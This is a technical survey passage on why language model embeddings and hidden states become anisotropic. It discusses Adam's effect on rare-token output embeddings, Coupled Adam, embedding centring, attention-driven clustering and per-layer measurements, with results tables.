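Adam keeps two running averages for every coordinate of every parameter: m, the average gradient, and v, the average squared gradient, known as the second moment. Apart from a correction for the first steps of training, each update is

−η m / (√v + ε)

where η is the learning rate and ε a small constant that prevents division by zero. A coordinate with small gradients therefore takes larger steps than its gradients alone would give it.

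The size of an output embedding's gradients depends on how common its token is. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk measured v, Adam's running average of squared gradients, during the training of three models. They found it roughly proportional to token frequency, with linear fits explaining 85 per cent of the variance on average. This happens for two reasons. When a token is the target, its squared gradient is about equally large whether the token is common or rare, but common tokens are the target more often. When a token isn't the target, its squared gradient contains pᵢ², the square of its predicted probability, and they found that the average of pᵢ² is also proportional to frequency.

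Adam divides by √v, so a token 100 times rarer than another takes steps about ten times as large for the same gradient. The scales in the table would fit if B were 25 times rarer than A, and C 100 times rarer than A. With these scales, the mean of the three embeddings moves by −1.0h in a single step.

Unequal scales alone do not keep the mean drifting. With the same scales, the updates sum to −3h when A is the target, +1h when B is and +6h when C is. If A, B and C are the targets as often as the model predicts, in 50, 30 and 20 per cent of cases, these sums average to zero. A net drift can arise early in training because the model gives rare tokens far too much probability. Their embeddings then move away from h more than towards it, and Adam magnifies those movements.

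The scales also change over time. Kar (2026), in *Why Adaptive Optimizers Underestimate Rare Tokens*, describes the cycle for a single rare token. When the token finally appears as the target, its large gradient raises v at once, which suppresses the step towards h. During the long gap that follows, v decays, so the small steps away from h grow relative to their gradients. Kar also gives the exact drift. Because the running averages mᵢ sum to zero over the vocabulary, the average of their products with the scales dᵢ is a covariance, and each coordinate of the mean embedding changes in one step by

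−η Cov(dᵢ, mᵢ)

The mean stays fixed only if scale and average gradient are uncorrelated across the vocabulary. Kar proved that the mean also stays fixed under Shampoo and Muon, two optimisers that rescale whole matrices instead of single coordinates. Adam, Adafactor and Lion can move it. In a small classification problem with 512 classes, 128 of which never occurred, the optimisers that conserve the mean changed it by less than 10⁻¹⁵ in 300 steps, and each of the others moved it by at least 0.36. The mean can still drift in models trained with Muon, because practitioners usually apply Muon to the hidden layers and train the output layer with a variant of Adam.

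Fine-tuning can start the same process. *A Deafening Silence* (2026) examines tokens that never occur as targets in the new training data. Their output embeddings receive only pushes away from h. These pushes are small but agree in sign, so m and √v shrink together and Adam's step approaches the full learning rate. Untied input embeddings, by contrast, receive a gradient only when their token occurs. In five untied settings, between 35 and 51 per cent of the input-embedding parameters still had v = 0 after training, whereas none of the output-embedding parameters did. Raising ε slowed the drift, as expected if Adam's division by √v causes it.

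All of these pushes lie along hidden states. If hidden states pointed in unrelated directions from one position to the next, most of the drift would cancel over time. A large offset in the output embeddings therefore requires hidden states that already share a direction, and the output layer alone doesn't explain where that shared direction comes from.

### Coupled Adam

To test whether the second moment causes the offset, Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk changed one line of Adam. Their version, Coupled Adam, replaces each token's second moment v with the average v over the vocabulary, separately for each coordinate. All embeddings then take steps on the same scale, and the updates sum to zero again. They used Coupled Adam only for the embeddings and standard Adam for every other parameter.

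They trained models of 125, 355 and 760 million parameters on 5, 10 and 20 billion tokens of web text, with three random seeds each, and did four larger runs once each. All models had tied weights. Besides test loss, they measured average accuracy on seven language tasks and R, the relative length of the mean embedding. They also compared the cosines between word pairs with human ratings of their similarity. In the table, the first number in each cell is for standard Adam and the second for Coupled Adam.

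| Parameters | Tokens | R | Correlation with human ratings | Test loss | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 355M | 5B | 0.67 / 0.01 | 0.16 / 0.56 | 2.95 / 2.93 | 0.352 / 0.350 |
| 355M | 10B | 0.74 / 0.01 | 0.10 / 0.57 | 2.86 / 2.83 | 0.359 / 0.365 |
| 355M | 20B | 0.82 / 0.02 | 0.05 / 0.57 | 2.79 / 2.75 | 0.366 / 0.372 |
| 1.3B | 26B | 0.45 / 0.03 | 0.53 / 0.66 | 2.433 / 2.448 | 0.402 / 0.396 |
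| 1.3B | 105B | 0.43 / 0.09 | 0.52 / 0.67 | 2.278 / 2.277 | 0.446 / 0.447 |
| 2.6B | 52B | 0.40 / 0.06 | 0.55 / 0.66 | 2.257 / 2.273 | 0.451 / 0.441 |
| 2.6B | 210B | 0.41 / 0.14 | 0.54 / 0.67 | 2.131 / 2.129 | 0.490 / 0.492 |

The effect on the offset is large at every model size. The two versions of each model differ only in how they treat v for the embeddings, so the experiment shows that Adam's per-token scaling causes most of the offset in these models.

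With standard Adam, the offset also grows with more training data. For the 355M model, R rises from 0.67 to 0.82 between 5 and 20 billion tokens, and the 125M and 760M models follow the same pattern. Above a billion parameters, R hardly changes with more data, though the mean vector still gets longer, from 0.68 to 0.96 in the 2.6B model. The larger models also differ from the smaller ones in architecture, dataset and batch size, so we can't tell from the table whether model size explains their lower R.

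Coupled Adam also leaves a small offset that grows with the amount of training data, reaching R = 0.14 in the longest run. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk suspect that weight tying is the cause. A tied embedding also receives gradients from its use at the model's input, and these need not sum to zero. They did not train untied models to test this.

Coupled Adam improves language modelling much less than it changes the geometry. At 20 billion tokens, it lowered the loss of the three small models by 0.03 to 0.06 and raised accuracy by less than a percentage point. At 5 billion tokens, it slightly lowered accuracy in all three. The 1.3B and 2.6B models did worse with it on the shorter runs. On runs four times as long, the loss differed by only 0.001 to 0.002, and each version was trained only once. The correlation with human ratings rose by 0.11 to 0.15 in all four comparisons of the larger models,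 whether or not the model predicted text better.

Part of that rise may come from using cosine as the score, since an offset distorts cosines. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk did not score the standard embeddings after subtracting their mean. Doing so would have separated this effect from a real difference in what the embeddings encode.

The lower loss in the small models also does not show that the offset was harmful, because Coupled Adam changes how fast common and rare tokens learn relative to each other, which affects more than the offset. Two further experiments with the 125M model make the offset an unlikely explanation for the difference in loss. Training the embeddings by gradient descent with momentum, with a tuned learning rate, left almost no offset, yet at 20 billion tokens the loss was 3.00, against 2.97 for Coupled Adam and 3.03 for standard Adam. When Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk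 multiplied the shared second moment by powers of two, from 2⁵ down to 2⁻⁵, the length of the mean embedding rose from 0.01 to 1.32, but the loss stayed between 2.97 and 2.99.

Over the same range, the partition-function ratio fell from 0.97 to 0.01 because the embeddings had grown longer. A ratio that low looks like extreme anisotropy, but R never exceeded 0.06.

Kar found another effect that Coupled Adam removes. Because Adam suppresses the steps towards h, a rare token ends up with less probability than its frequency warrants. The size of this bias depends mainly on

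κ = (1 − β₂) / (qB)

where q is the token's frequency, B the number of tokens in a batch and β₂ the setting that controls how slowly v forgets. For RMSProp, which is Adam without momentum, and a token that appears at regular intervals, the model's probability settles at about 77 per cent of the true frequency when κ = 1 and at 3 per cent when κ = 10. Random intervals make the bias worse at high κ. Coupled Adam nearly eliminated it in Kar's simulations, but subtracting the mean embedding leaves it unchanged.

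In the small models of Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk, with β₂ = 0.95 and about 100,000 tokens per batch, κ exceeds 1 only for tokens that occur less than once in two million. The vocabulary has 50,304 tokens, so tokens this rare can make up at most 2.5 per cent of the text, and the bias probably accounts for little of the improvement in loss.

### Centring the output embeddings

The mean can also be removed directly, without changing how fast any token learns. In *Output Embedding Centering for Stable LLM Pretraining*, Stollenwerk, Lokrantz and Hertzberg (2026) subtracted the mean output embedding μ from every output embedding after each training step. This lowers every logit by the same amount, μ·h. The softmax divides exp(lᵢ) by a sum of such terms, so the common factor exp(−μ·h) cancels and the probabilities don't change.

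Gao and colleagues argued that the narrow cone limits what a model can express. The offset cannot cause such a limit in the output layer, because the layer can make the same predictions with centred embeddings as with an offset of any size. Other limits, such as having far fewer dimensions than tokens, remain with or without the offset.

The gradients are unaffected too, provided the weights are untied. Kar shows that, in exact arithmetic and without weight decay, a model that centres its output embeddings at every step makes the same predictions throughout training as one that never does. With tied weights, centring also subtracts μ from every input vector, which changes the model's computation. The offset can also matter because of weight decay, extra loss terms that depend on the size of the logits, and rounding.

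The mean logit equals μ·h, so an offset aligned with the hidden states makes all the logits large together, and larger numbers are rounded more coarsely. Stollenwerk and colleagues give an example of eleven tokens, where one has a logit of 128.5 and the other ten have 128. The first token's probability is 0.142. Between 128 and 256, bfloat16, the 16-bit number format common in training, can represent only whole numbers, so 128.5 becomes 128 and the probability drops to 0.091. After centring, the logits would be about 0.45 and −0.05, and rounding would hardly affect them. *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (2026) suggests the same drift of the mean as a possible reason why logits grow more at higher learning rates and over longer training.

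Stollenwerk and colleagues compared centring with four other ways to keep logits small. Weight decay shrinks all the output weights slightly at each step. Z-loss adds a penalty on the squared logarithm of the softmax denominator. Soft-capping uses a function to keep each logit between −30 and 30. Their own second method, μ-loss, penalises the squared length of μ instead of removing it. They trained models of 16 to 221 million parameters on 13.1 billion tokens at seven learning rates from 0.0003 to 0.3, with and without weight tying. High learning rates in small models reproduce instabilities that otherwise appear only in large ones, so researchers can study them with less compute.

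The outcome measure is learning-rate sensitivity. For each learning rate, it takes the final loss, or the loss before training if that is lower, and subtracts the best loss across all seven rates. The average of these differences is zero if every learning rate works equally well. These are the results for untied weights:

| Parameters | No method | Weight decay | Z-loss | Soft-capping | μ-loss | Centring |
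| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 16M | 0.306 | 0.211 | 0.054 | 0.032 | 0.031 | 0.028 |
| 29M | 0.391 | 0.381 | 0.033 | 0.024 | 0.027 | 0.029 |
| 57M | 0.508 | 0.102 | 0.235 | 0.035 | 0.031 | 0.041 |
| 109M | 0.344 | 0.231 | 0.118 | 0.050 | 0.046 | 0.051 |
| 221M | 0.412 | 0.253 | 0.109 | 0.073 | 0.056 | 0.061 |

Centring works better than z-loss at every size and about as well as soft-capping. The ranking is similar with tied weights, where the 221M model scores 0.330 without any method, 0.109 with z-loss, 0.055 with soft-capping and 0.066 with centring. Whether a run diverges is partly chance, so Stollenwerk and colleagues treat soft-capping, μ-loss and centring as equally good. Z-loss remains worse even after tuning, with the untied 221M model scoring 0.101 at the best of four penalty strengths.

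Centring in an untied model changes only the offset, so these runs isolate the offset's effect better than Coupled Adam does. With the offset removed, training stays stable at learning rates that otherwise make it diverge. But soft-capping gives the same stability while leaving a large offset in place at high learning rates. The direct cause of divergence is therefore the size of the logits, and the offset contributes by making them large.

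### Changing the training signal for rare tokens

*Rare Tokens Degenerate All Tokens* (2021) keeps the optimiser and alters the gradients of rare tokens instead. It weakens the gradients that push a rare token's embedding away from hidden states whose target is a common token, and weakens them more the rarer the token is. For the rarest tokens, it also weakens the push away from hidden states whose target is a moderately rare token. Under plain gradient descent, this change would create an offset, because the other tokens' steps away from h would no longer fully cancel the target's step towards it. With Adam, which enlarges the steps of rare tokens, the change acts as a partial correction.

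*Mitigating Frequency Bias and Anisotropy in Language Model Pre-Training with Syntactic Smoothing* (2024) changes the training targets. Syntactic smoothing divides a fraction α of the target probability among tokens that occur as similar parts of speech and leaves the rest on the correct token. The gradient becomes −(tᵢ − pᵢ)h, where tᵢ is token i's share. The shares sum to 1, so the gradients still sum to zero. But a rare verb now gets a small pull towards h whenever another verb is the target, not only when it is the target itself. Ordinary label smoothing, an older technique, divides α equally among all tokens.

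The experiment used an 8-layer RoBERTa-style model, trained to fill in masked words on a corpus of about 10 million words. It measured anisotropy as the average cosine between the hidden states of 1,000 random token pairs, averaged over the layers. It also measured frequency bias on pairs of sentences where only one sentence is grammatical. This bias is the model's accuracy when the grammatical sentence has the more frequent words minus its accuracy when the grammatical sentence has the rarer words, in percentage points.

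| Training targets | Average cosine | Frequency bias |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | 0.513 | 9.8 |
| Label smoothing, α = 0.2 | 0.402 | 5.5 |
| Label smoothing, α = 0.5 | 0.403 | 2.7 |
| Syntactic smoothing, α = 0.2 | 0.397 | 2.9 |
| Syntactic smoothing, α = 0.5 | 0.338 | −0.2 |
| Syntactic smoothing, α falling from 0.8 to 0 | 0.310 | 5.2 |

Syntactic smoothing lowered the average cosine similarity from 0.513 to 0.310 at best. Plain label smoothing, which uses no grammatical information, achieved more than half of that reduction, so most of the effect doesn't depend on which tokens share the signal.

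Frequency bias and average cosine had a correlation of 0.73 across checkpoints from the second half of training. But checkpoints of the same model resemble each other, so they provide less evidence than the same number of separate models would. The final models also don't fit this pattern. The one with the lowest average cosine has a frequency bias of 5.2, while the model trained with label smoothing at α = 0.5 has a bias of 2.7 and a much higher average cosine.

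The experiment shows that softer training targets make hidden states more dispersed in a small model. This doesn't establish that rare tokens caused the change, since smoothing also alters the targets of common tokens. The experiment also measured only hidden states, so it doesn't show whether the offset in the output embeddings shrank.

### Token frequency and curvature

Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers*, link token frequency to anisotropy in a different way. They assume that near any point, a model's vectors lie close to a smooth curved surface with far fewer dimensions than the full space. A vector's deviation from a nearby centre then has one part along the surface and one part perpendicular to it. Over a short distance t, the surface bends away from its tangent plane by an amount proportional to t², so the perpendicular part is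 much smaller than the part along the surface.

The gradient of a linear layer's weights is a sum of products of the layer's inputs and the gradients at its outputs. The gradient's perpendicular component is therefore smaller than its tangent component by a factor of about t, so training strengthens the layer's response to tangent directions first. Later layers then depend more on those directions, so later gradients also point more towards them. Bernas and colleagues argue that the vectors of frequent tokens stay closest to their centres, where t is smallest and the bias towards tangent directions is strongest.

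This argument implies that most of the cloud's variance lies in a few directions, but it doesn't imply anything about a common offset. Bernas and colleagues subtract a mean before their main test and use a variant of IsoScore, which ignores offsets. Their account and the one based on Adam could therefore both be right.

To check the role of frequency, one study tracked token embeddings over training checkpoints after warm-up and measured how far each embedding strayed from its own average position. In the Pythia and SmolLM2 models, which predict the next token, this distance had a correlation of about −0.5 with log token frequency, so the embeddings of frequent tokens tended to move less. In EuroBERT, which fills in masked words, the correlation was −0.2 for the 210-million-parameter model and 0.1 for the 610-million-parameter model.

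A correlation of −0.5 accounts for about a quarter of the variance. It relates frequency to movement during training, so it does not measure whether different embeddings point in similar directions. Adam's scaling would also make movement depend on frequency even without a curved surface. Bernas and colleagues regard EuroBERT as a weaker case of the same pattern and suggest that its masking or balanced multilingual data may be responsible. But they tested neither explanation, and the larger model's correlation has the wrong sign.

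The main test covered ten models. For each, it used the directions in which hidden states varied most early in training as a stand-in for the tangent directions, and compared the gradient's squared size per dimension in those directions with that in an equal number of perpendicular directions. In the 610M EuroBERT, the ratio of the two ranged from 11 to 69 across layers early in training, and fell to 1.6 at the last layer late in training. Removing the stand-in directions usually made the gradients' variance more even than removing the same number of other directions did.

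Most of this would happen without any curvature. The weight gradient is a sum of products with the layer's inputs, so it tends to be large wherever the inputs vary most, whether the surface is flat or curved. The test shows that uneven hidden states occur together with uneven gradients. A test for curvature would need comparison directions that match the tangent ones in variance as well as in number.

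## Causes in attention and depth: why hidden states drift together

Output embeddings develop a large common offset only if the hidden states already share a direction. Part of that shared direction comes from attention, the step in which a Transformer layer combines vectors from different positions. Attention averages these vectors, and different averages of the same set tend to be similar.

### Attention as averaging

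An attention head multiplies the hidden state at each position by three learned matrices to produce a query, a key and a value. Position i's score for position j is the dot product of i's query and j's key, divided by a constant. A softmax turns position i's scores into weights, and the head's output at position i is the weighted average of the values. In models that predict the next token, the average covers only position i and the positions before it.

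A layer runs several heads in parallel and adds their combined output to the original hidden state. This addition is called a residual connection, or skip connection. A feed-forward network then processes each position separately, usually with a residual connection of its own.

Suppose a text has ten tokens, whose vectors are perpendicular and have length 1. Every position weighs all ten equally, and the value matrix leaves vectors unchanged. Each layer then adds the mean of the ten vectors to every one of them. The mean doubles, while each vector's deviation from the mean stays the same. After L layers, the cosine between any two of the vectors is

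cos = (4^L − 1) / (4^L + 9)

which gives 0, 0.23, 0.60 and 0.86 for zero to three layers. The dimension doesn't appear in the formula, so the cosines are the same in ten dimensions as in 10,000. For n tokens, the 9 becomes n − 1, so a longer text takes more layers to align.

If each layer has a new random value matrix instead of the identity, and the matrix preserves lengths on average, the vectors still align but take twice as many layers. In high dimension, the matrix turns the mean into a vector nearly perpendicular to the old mean. Adding the two doubles the mean's squared length instead of quadrupling it, so after L layers it has grown by a factor of 2^L instead of 4^L.

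| Layers | 10 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10 tokens, random value matrices |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.23 | 0.00 | 0.09 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.01 | 0.23 |
| 3 | 0.86 | 0.06 | 0.41 |
| 6 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| 12 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Tokens can still differ when the cosine between their vectors is near 1. In this example, subtracting the mean recovers the original deviations exactly, at any depth. But without the residual connection, all ten vectors would be identical after one layer.

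### Loss of rank in pure attention

Real attention weights vary across positions and change with the input, but Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas (2021), in *Attention is not all you need*, proved that tokens still become identical in a network made only of attention layers, without residual connections or feed-forward networks. Let r be the distance from the set of hidden states to the nearest set in which all positions have the same vector. After one layer, this distance is at most c·r³, where c grows with the size of the weights and the number of heads.

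The cube comes from two effects. If the hidden states are nearly equal, all positions compute nearly the same attention weights, and the weights differ between positions only by order r². These differences then multiply vectors that differ only by r, which gives a result of order r³.

Let s = √c·r. After each layer, s is at most the cube of its previous value. If s starts at 0.9, the bound falls to 0.73, 0.39, 0.06 and 0.0002 over four layers. If s starts above 1, the bound grows with depth and does not guarantee collapse. Dong and colleagues nevertheless observed collapse well outside the range that the theorem covers. They removed the residual connections from the language models BERT, ALBERT and XLNet and ran them on 128-token passages from Wikipedia biographies. In all three models, the hidden states converged rapidly towards a single vector, both before and after training.

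With residual connections, the theorem no longer applies. The output becomes a sum over paths that can skip layers, including one that skips every layer and carries the original vectors through unchanged. For infinitely many choices of weights, r never shrinks. This shows only that collapse can be avoided, since the simplest such choice sets all the value matrices to zero, which switches attention off.

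Feed-forward networks weaken the bound by multiplying c by a factor that measures how much they can stretch distances. When the three models ran without residual connections, their feed-forward networks did not seem to slow the collapse, but they were receiving inputs very unlike those they had trained on.

### Clustering as depth grows

*A mathematical perspective on Transformers* (Geshkovski, Letrouit and colleagues, 2023) studies an idealised model that keeps the residual connection but has no feed-forward networks and sets the query, key and value matrices to the identity. Each token xᵢ is a point on the unit sphere, and depth is a continuous time t. Each token moves towards a weighted average of all tokens, in which token xⱼ has weight proportional to exp(β xᵢ·xⱼ). When β is large, a token attends mostly to itself and to the tokens closest to it.

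A theorem from earlier work on synchronisation applies to this model. In three or more dimensions, all tokens converge to a single point as t goes to infinity, for any β ≥ 0 and almost every starting arrangement. The exceptions, such as two tokens at exactly opposite points, have probability zero.

If the n tokens start out perpendicular, all pairs have the same cosine at any later time, and Geshkovski and colleagues derive an equation for it that doesn't contain the dimension. For β = 0, where all weights are equal, the solution is

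cos = (e^(2t) − 1) / (e^(2t) + n − 1)

This is the formula from the ten-token example, with e^(2t) in place of 4^L. A larger β slows the cosine's initial rise, because each token then gives most of its weight to itself. With ten tokens, the initial rise is about 16 times slower at β = 5 than at β = 0.

The theorem describes infinite depth, but real models have at most a few hundred layers. The tokens converge exponentially if they all start in one hemisphere, but the guaranteed rate can be tiny. For 32 tokens and β = 4, the proof guarantees only that the remaining gap shrinks by a factor of e every 190,000 units of time, or roughly 190,000 layers.

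Well before that, the tokens gather in several clusters. In simulations on a circle, they settled into two at β = 4 and three at β = 9. *The Mean-Field Dynamics of Transformers* (Rigollet, 2025) reviews proofs that well-separated clusters can last for a time that grows exponentially with β before they merge. *Emergence of meta-stable clustering in mean-field transformer models* (Bruno, Pasqualotto and Agazzi, 2024) proves a related result for very many tokens that start almost evenly spread. At realistic depths, then, the model can predict several groups of similar hidden states instead of a single direction.

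The trained model ALBERT behaves much as the theory predicts. It uses the same weights in every layer, as the idealised model does, so it can run for more layers than it had in training. Geshkovski and colleagues ran it on a paragraph from Wikipedia and found that the cosines between tokens moved towards 1 over 24 layers, and closer still when they extended the model to 48.

The position of layer normalisation affects how quickly hidden states drift together. In the original Transformer, each layer normalises the vectors after adding the attention output. GPT and Llama models instead normalise only the input to attention, so the vectors get longer as layers add to them, and each new addition turns them less. Rigollet shows that the gap between 1 and the cosine between vectors shrinks with depth t like e^(−2t) in the first design and like 1/t² in the second. In the ten-token example, normalising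 only the input to attention lowers the cosine from 0.86 to 0.79 after three layers and from 0.998 to 0.96 after six.

Long texts can make attention outputs more alike, because a softmax over many positions gives each one little weight unless the scores are large. Suppose all pairs of n tokens have cosine ρ, and attention multiplies their similarities by a factor β. As n grows, the outputs of a single attention layer, before the residual connection, become parallel if β stays a fixed fraction below log n/(1 − ρ). For 1,000 tokens and ρ = 0.5, this threshold is about 14. Some models therefore scale their attention scores with log n.

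### Why trained models need not collapse

All these clustering results assume that the value matrix moves tokens towards the average. If the value matrix is h times the identity, each layer of the ten-token example multiplies the mean by 1 + h. For h between −2 and 0, the mean shrinks at each layer and the cosines fall towards −1/9. Geshkovski and colleagues note that tokens repel one another in their model when the value matrix is minus the identity.

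*Setting the Record Straight on Transformer Oversmoothing* (Dovonon, Bronstein and Kusner, 2024) turns this into a general condition. Its analysis keeps the residual connection, leaves out layer normalisation and feed-forward networks, and assumes that attention weights and value matrices are the same in every layer. Let H be the product of the value matrix and the matrix that projects the head's output back into the hidden state. As depth goes to infinity, every position converges to the same direction if the eigenvalues of H are all positive, but not if they all lie between −1 and 0.

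In the second case, the hidden states usually still end up on a single line through the origin, so their rank falls to 1. But they point in opposite directions along that line, as in the centred needle described earlier. Measuring rank would therefore show complete collapse, even though the average cosine stays below 1.

Dovonon and colleagues also measured trained models. In the image models that they tested on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, similarity rose with depth. In a small image model trained on CIFAR-100, a set of tiny pictures, it fell. In Crammed BERT, the only language model in the comparison, it went up and down. They then recorded how much each kind of component changed the average cosine:

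| Model | Layer normalisation | Attention | Feed-forward network |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ViT-Ti (CIFAR-100) | +0.006 | +0.040 | −0.078 |
| ViT-S | −0.057 | +0.129 | +0.258 |
| ViT-B | −0.061 | +0.163 | +0.005 |
| ViT-L | +0.002 | +0.072 | −0.058 |
| DeiT-B | −0.064 | +0.192 | −0.052 |
| DeiT3-L | −0.166 | +0.211 | +0.117 |
| Crammed BERT | −0.274 | +0.263 | +0.111 |

Attention raised the cosine in all seven models, as the averaging account predicts. Layer normalisation lowered it in five and hardly changed it in the other two. Feed-forward networks sometimes raised it and sometimes lowered it. Dong and colleagues had argued that layer normalisation plays no role because it cannot raise the rank of a matrix, but that argument doesn't apply to cosines, which can fall while the rank stays the same.

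Training models with restricted eigenvalues gave a weaker confirmation. In the CIFAR-100 model, eigenvalues between −1 and 0 made hidden states less similar, and eigenvalues between 0 and 1 made them more similar. On ImageNet, neither restriction changed cosine similarity much. In Crammed BERT, the negative range lowered it somewhat and the positive range had little effect. Dovonon and colleagues suspect that the learned weights of layer normalisation are responsible, because a negative weight before attention reverses the sign of its output. The eigenvalue condition is therefore a poor predictor of how similar a full model's hidden states will be, although it explains well why collapse isn't inevitable.

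### Transformers without a vocabulary of rare words

If rare tokens were the only cause of anisotropy, models without rare tokens should not have it. Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2023) tested this in *Is Anisotropy Inherent to Transformers?* and concluded that anisotropy "might actually be inherent" to Transformers. The later version of the study is titled *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers*, without the "might".

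CharacterBERT, CANINE, MANTa-LM and ByT5, which build their vectors from characters or bytes, all had a clearly positive average cosine between randomly chosen hidden states in at least one layer. The models that both read and predict characters or bytes tended to have higher values than those that predict words or word pieces. These models are not a perfect test of whether uneven token frequencies cause anisotropy, since bytes also differ in frequency, and some byte values never occur in valid text.

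Speech and image models provide better evidence that token frequency can't be the general cause of anisotropy, though it may add to it in language models. In three families of speech models (wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT and Whisper), every layer had an average cosine similarity of at least 0.2. The average was also substantial in some layers of two image Transformers, BEiT and DeiT. DeiT learns to sort photographs into 1,000 classes of roughly equal size, so it has no rare classes whose output vectors could drift as rare tokens' embeddings do.

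Attention can't be enough to cause anisotropy either. The image Transformer MiT had an average cosine near zero, and ViT's was low in every layer. Most convolutional networks, which combine neighbouring parts of an image without attention, were close to isotropic. Many of them subtract the mean over a batch of examples, which removes a common offset, but ConvNeXt was close to isotropic without doing this.

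The study also reports that in some models, anisotropy does not correlate across layers with the length of the mean hidden state, and suggests that an offset from zero doesn't always explain anisotropy. But the study used the mean of the unscaled vectors. When every vector is scaled to length 1, a high average cosine always comes with an offset. If the unscaled vectors get longer with depth while their directions spread out, the length of their mean can rise as the average cosine falls.

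### Untrained layers and sharp attention

To separate the effects of architecture from those of training, Godey and colleagues passed 16 sequences of 512 random embeddings through a single untrained BERT layer. They added the same random vector b to every embedding and varied its length. At every length, the outputs had a slightly higher average cosine similarity than the inputs. Attention also became sharper as b's length increased, with each position giving more of its weight to a few others.

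The algebra of the softmax explains the second effect. Let W be the query matrix combined with the key matrix, and ignore the small learned shifts. After adding b, position i's score for position j is proportional to

(xᵢ + b)·W(xⱼ + b) = xᵢ·Wxⱼ + b·Wxⱼ + xᵢ·Wb + b·Wb

The last two terms are the same for every j, so they cancel in the softmax. The second term remains, and it grows with b and doesn't depend on i, so a long offset makes all positions attend to the same tokens. The positions then all receive nearly the same average, which makes their outputs more alike.

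In training checkpoints of MultiBERT, a set of BERT models released for research, the mean query and mean key of most heads gradually lined up, pointing in the same direction in early layers and in opposite directions in late ones. Attention became sharper over the same period. Godey and colleagues propose that training favours sharp attention and that drift in the queries and keys produces it. However, the product of the mean query and the mean key cancels in the softmax, so their alignment alone can't sharpen attention. A long mean query can, if the keys vary along its direction. Godey and colleagues describe their evidence as a correlation and do not prove that sharp attention requires anisotropy.

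The effect of sharper attention on clustering depends on where the attention goes. Tokens that all attend to the same few positions move together, while a token that attends mostly to itself keeps its own direction. Self-attention of this kind explains why sharper attention slows clustering in the idealised sphere model, so that result doesn't contradict this account.

### From one text to many

Averaging within a text makes that text's hidden states similar, but two unrelated texts have different averages. The cosines in the Godey study come from pairs drawn from a whole dataset, so averaging within a text does not fully explain them.

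A small offset shared by all token embeddings can be enough to make hidden states drift together in deep layers. Suppose each embedding is a shared vector plus independent noise, and the shared vector's squared length is 1 per cent of the noise's. Two random embeddings then have an expected cosine of about 0.01. Averaging 500 embeddings preserves the shared vector but divides the noise's squared length by 500, so the shared vector's squared length becomes five times the noise's. The averages of two unrelated texts therefore have a cosine of about 5/6, or 0.83. As uniform attention adds such averages layer after layer, the cosine between hidden states from different texts approaches this value.

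### Condensation during training

Random value matrices are enough to align the hidden states of a text, so alignment should appear before any training. Liu and colleagues use the term "condensation" for the rise of cosines towards 1 within a single input. They tracked it in checkpoints of Olmo-3 7B, an open language model, from initialisation to the finished base model. For each checkpoint, they computed the average cosine between positions of the same passage at every layer, using 100 Wikipedia passages, and then the rank correlation between this average and layer number.

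The correlation was strongly positive at initialisation, decreased during training and eventually became negative. Condensation was therefore strongest in the untrained model, and training counteracted it. Liu and colleagues relate this to theoretical results on random query, key and value matrices. Geshkovski and colleagues show clustering in simulations of that case but leave the proof as an open problem.

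A rank correlation measures whether cosines rise or fall with depth, not how high they are. Cosines that rise steadily from 0.01 to 0.05 give a correlation of 1, and cosines that fall steadily from 0.95 to 0.90 give −1. The Olmo-3 result therefore describes the trend across layers in one model. Training does not always remove condensation. In the smallest GPT-2, cosines in the deep layers remain close to 1 after training, while larger GPT-2 models condense less.

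The offset of the output embeddings shows the opposite trend. It grew with the amount of training data in the smaller models that Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk trained with standard Adam. Condensation and this offset are therefore separate phenomena.

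## Measurements of trained models: shared offsets, outlier coordinates and differences between layers

Researchers have found anisotropy in almost every trained language model they have measured, but it takes several forms. It can be an offset spread over many coordinates, one coordinate that is huge for nearly every token, or a few extreme tokens among ordinary ones. Researchers can measure how common each form is and which layers have it, but to learn what causes it or whether it does harm, they have to change something in the model and compare the results.

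### Static word vectors

Before Transformers, word vectors were usually static, meaning that models such as word2vec and GloVe gave each word one vector whatever its context. Mu and Viswanath examined five sets of static English word vectors, all with 300 coordinates per vector, and found a common offset in every set. R, the relative length of the mean vector, ranged from 0.25 to 0.54. If all the vectors in a set were equally long, these values would correspond to average cosines from 0.06 to 0.29. *All Bark and No Bite* later reported measured average cosines of 0.13 for word2vec and 0.10 for GloVe.

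Subtracting the mean left the vectors far from isotropic. The variance along each principal component fell almost exponentially over roughly the first ten components, then stayed nearly level. The first two components varied with word frequency.

This doesn't contradict the finding of Biś and colleagues that Transformer token embeddings are nearly isotropic around their mean, because the two results concern different vectors and use different measures. Centring brings the average cosine close to zero even when some components dominate, so only the variances can show dominant components like those in the static vectors.

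### Differences between layers

*How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* extended these measurements to hidden states in 2019. It covered ELMo, a recurrent network with two layers, and the 12-layer versions of two Transformers, BERT and GPT-2. The average cosine similarity between random words was above zero in every layer except ELMo's input layer, which computes a word's vector from its characters alone. In GPT-2 it was about 0.6 in layers 2 to 8 and rose to almost 1 in layer 12. It generally rose with depth in the other models too, although it was higher in BERT's second-to-last layer than in its last. ELMo has no attention, so attention can't be the only source of a shared direction.

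Timkey and van Schijndel repeated the measurement on 500,000 token pairs from 128-token Wikipedia passages. They added RoBERTa, a model of the same design as BERT, and XLNet, another Transformer. The table gives the average cosine and, in brackets, the share of it that the largest coordinate contributes. Layer 0 is the input to the first layer.

| Model | Layer 0 | Layer 4 | Layer 8 | Layer 11 | Layer 12 |
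| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 | 0.484 (5%) | 0.549 (30%) | 0.461 (38%) | 0.640 (28%) | 0.885 (76%) |
| BERT | 0.066 (16%) | 0.283 (78%) | 0.326 (67%) | 0.506 (88%) | 0.370 (69%) |
| RoBERTa | 0.143 (73%) | 0.666 (80%) | 0.690 (67%) | 0.696 (67%) | 0.745 (66%) |
| XLNet | 0.037 (30%) | 0.169 (41%) | 0.826 (98%) | 0.981 (99.6%) | 0.884 (97%) |

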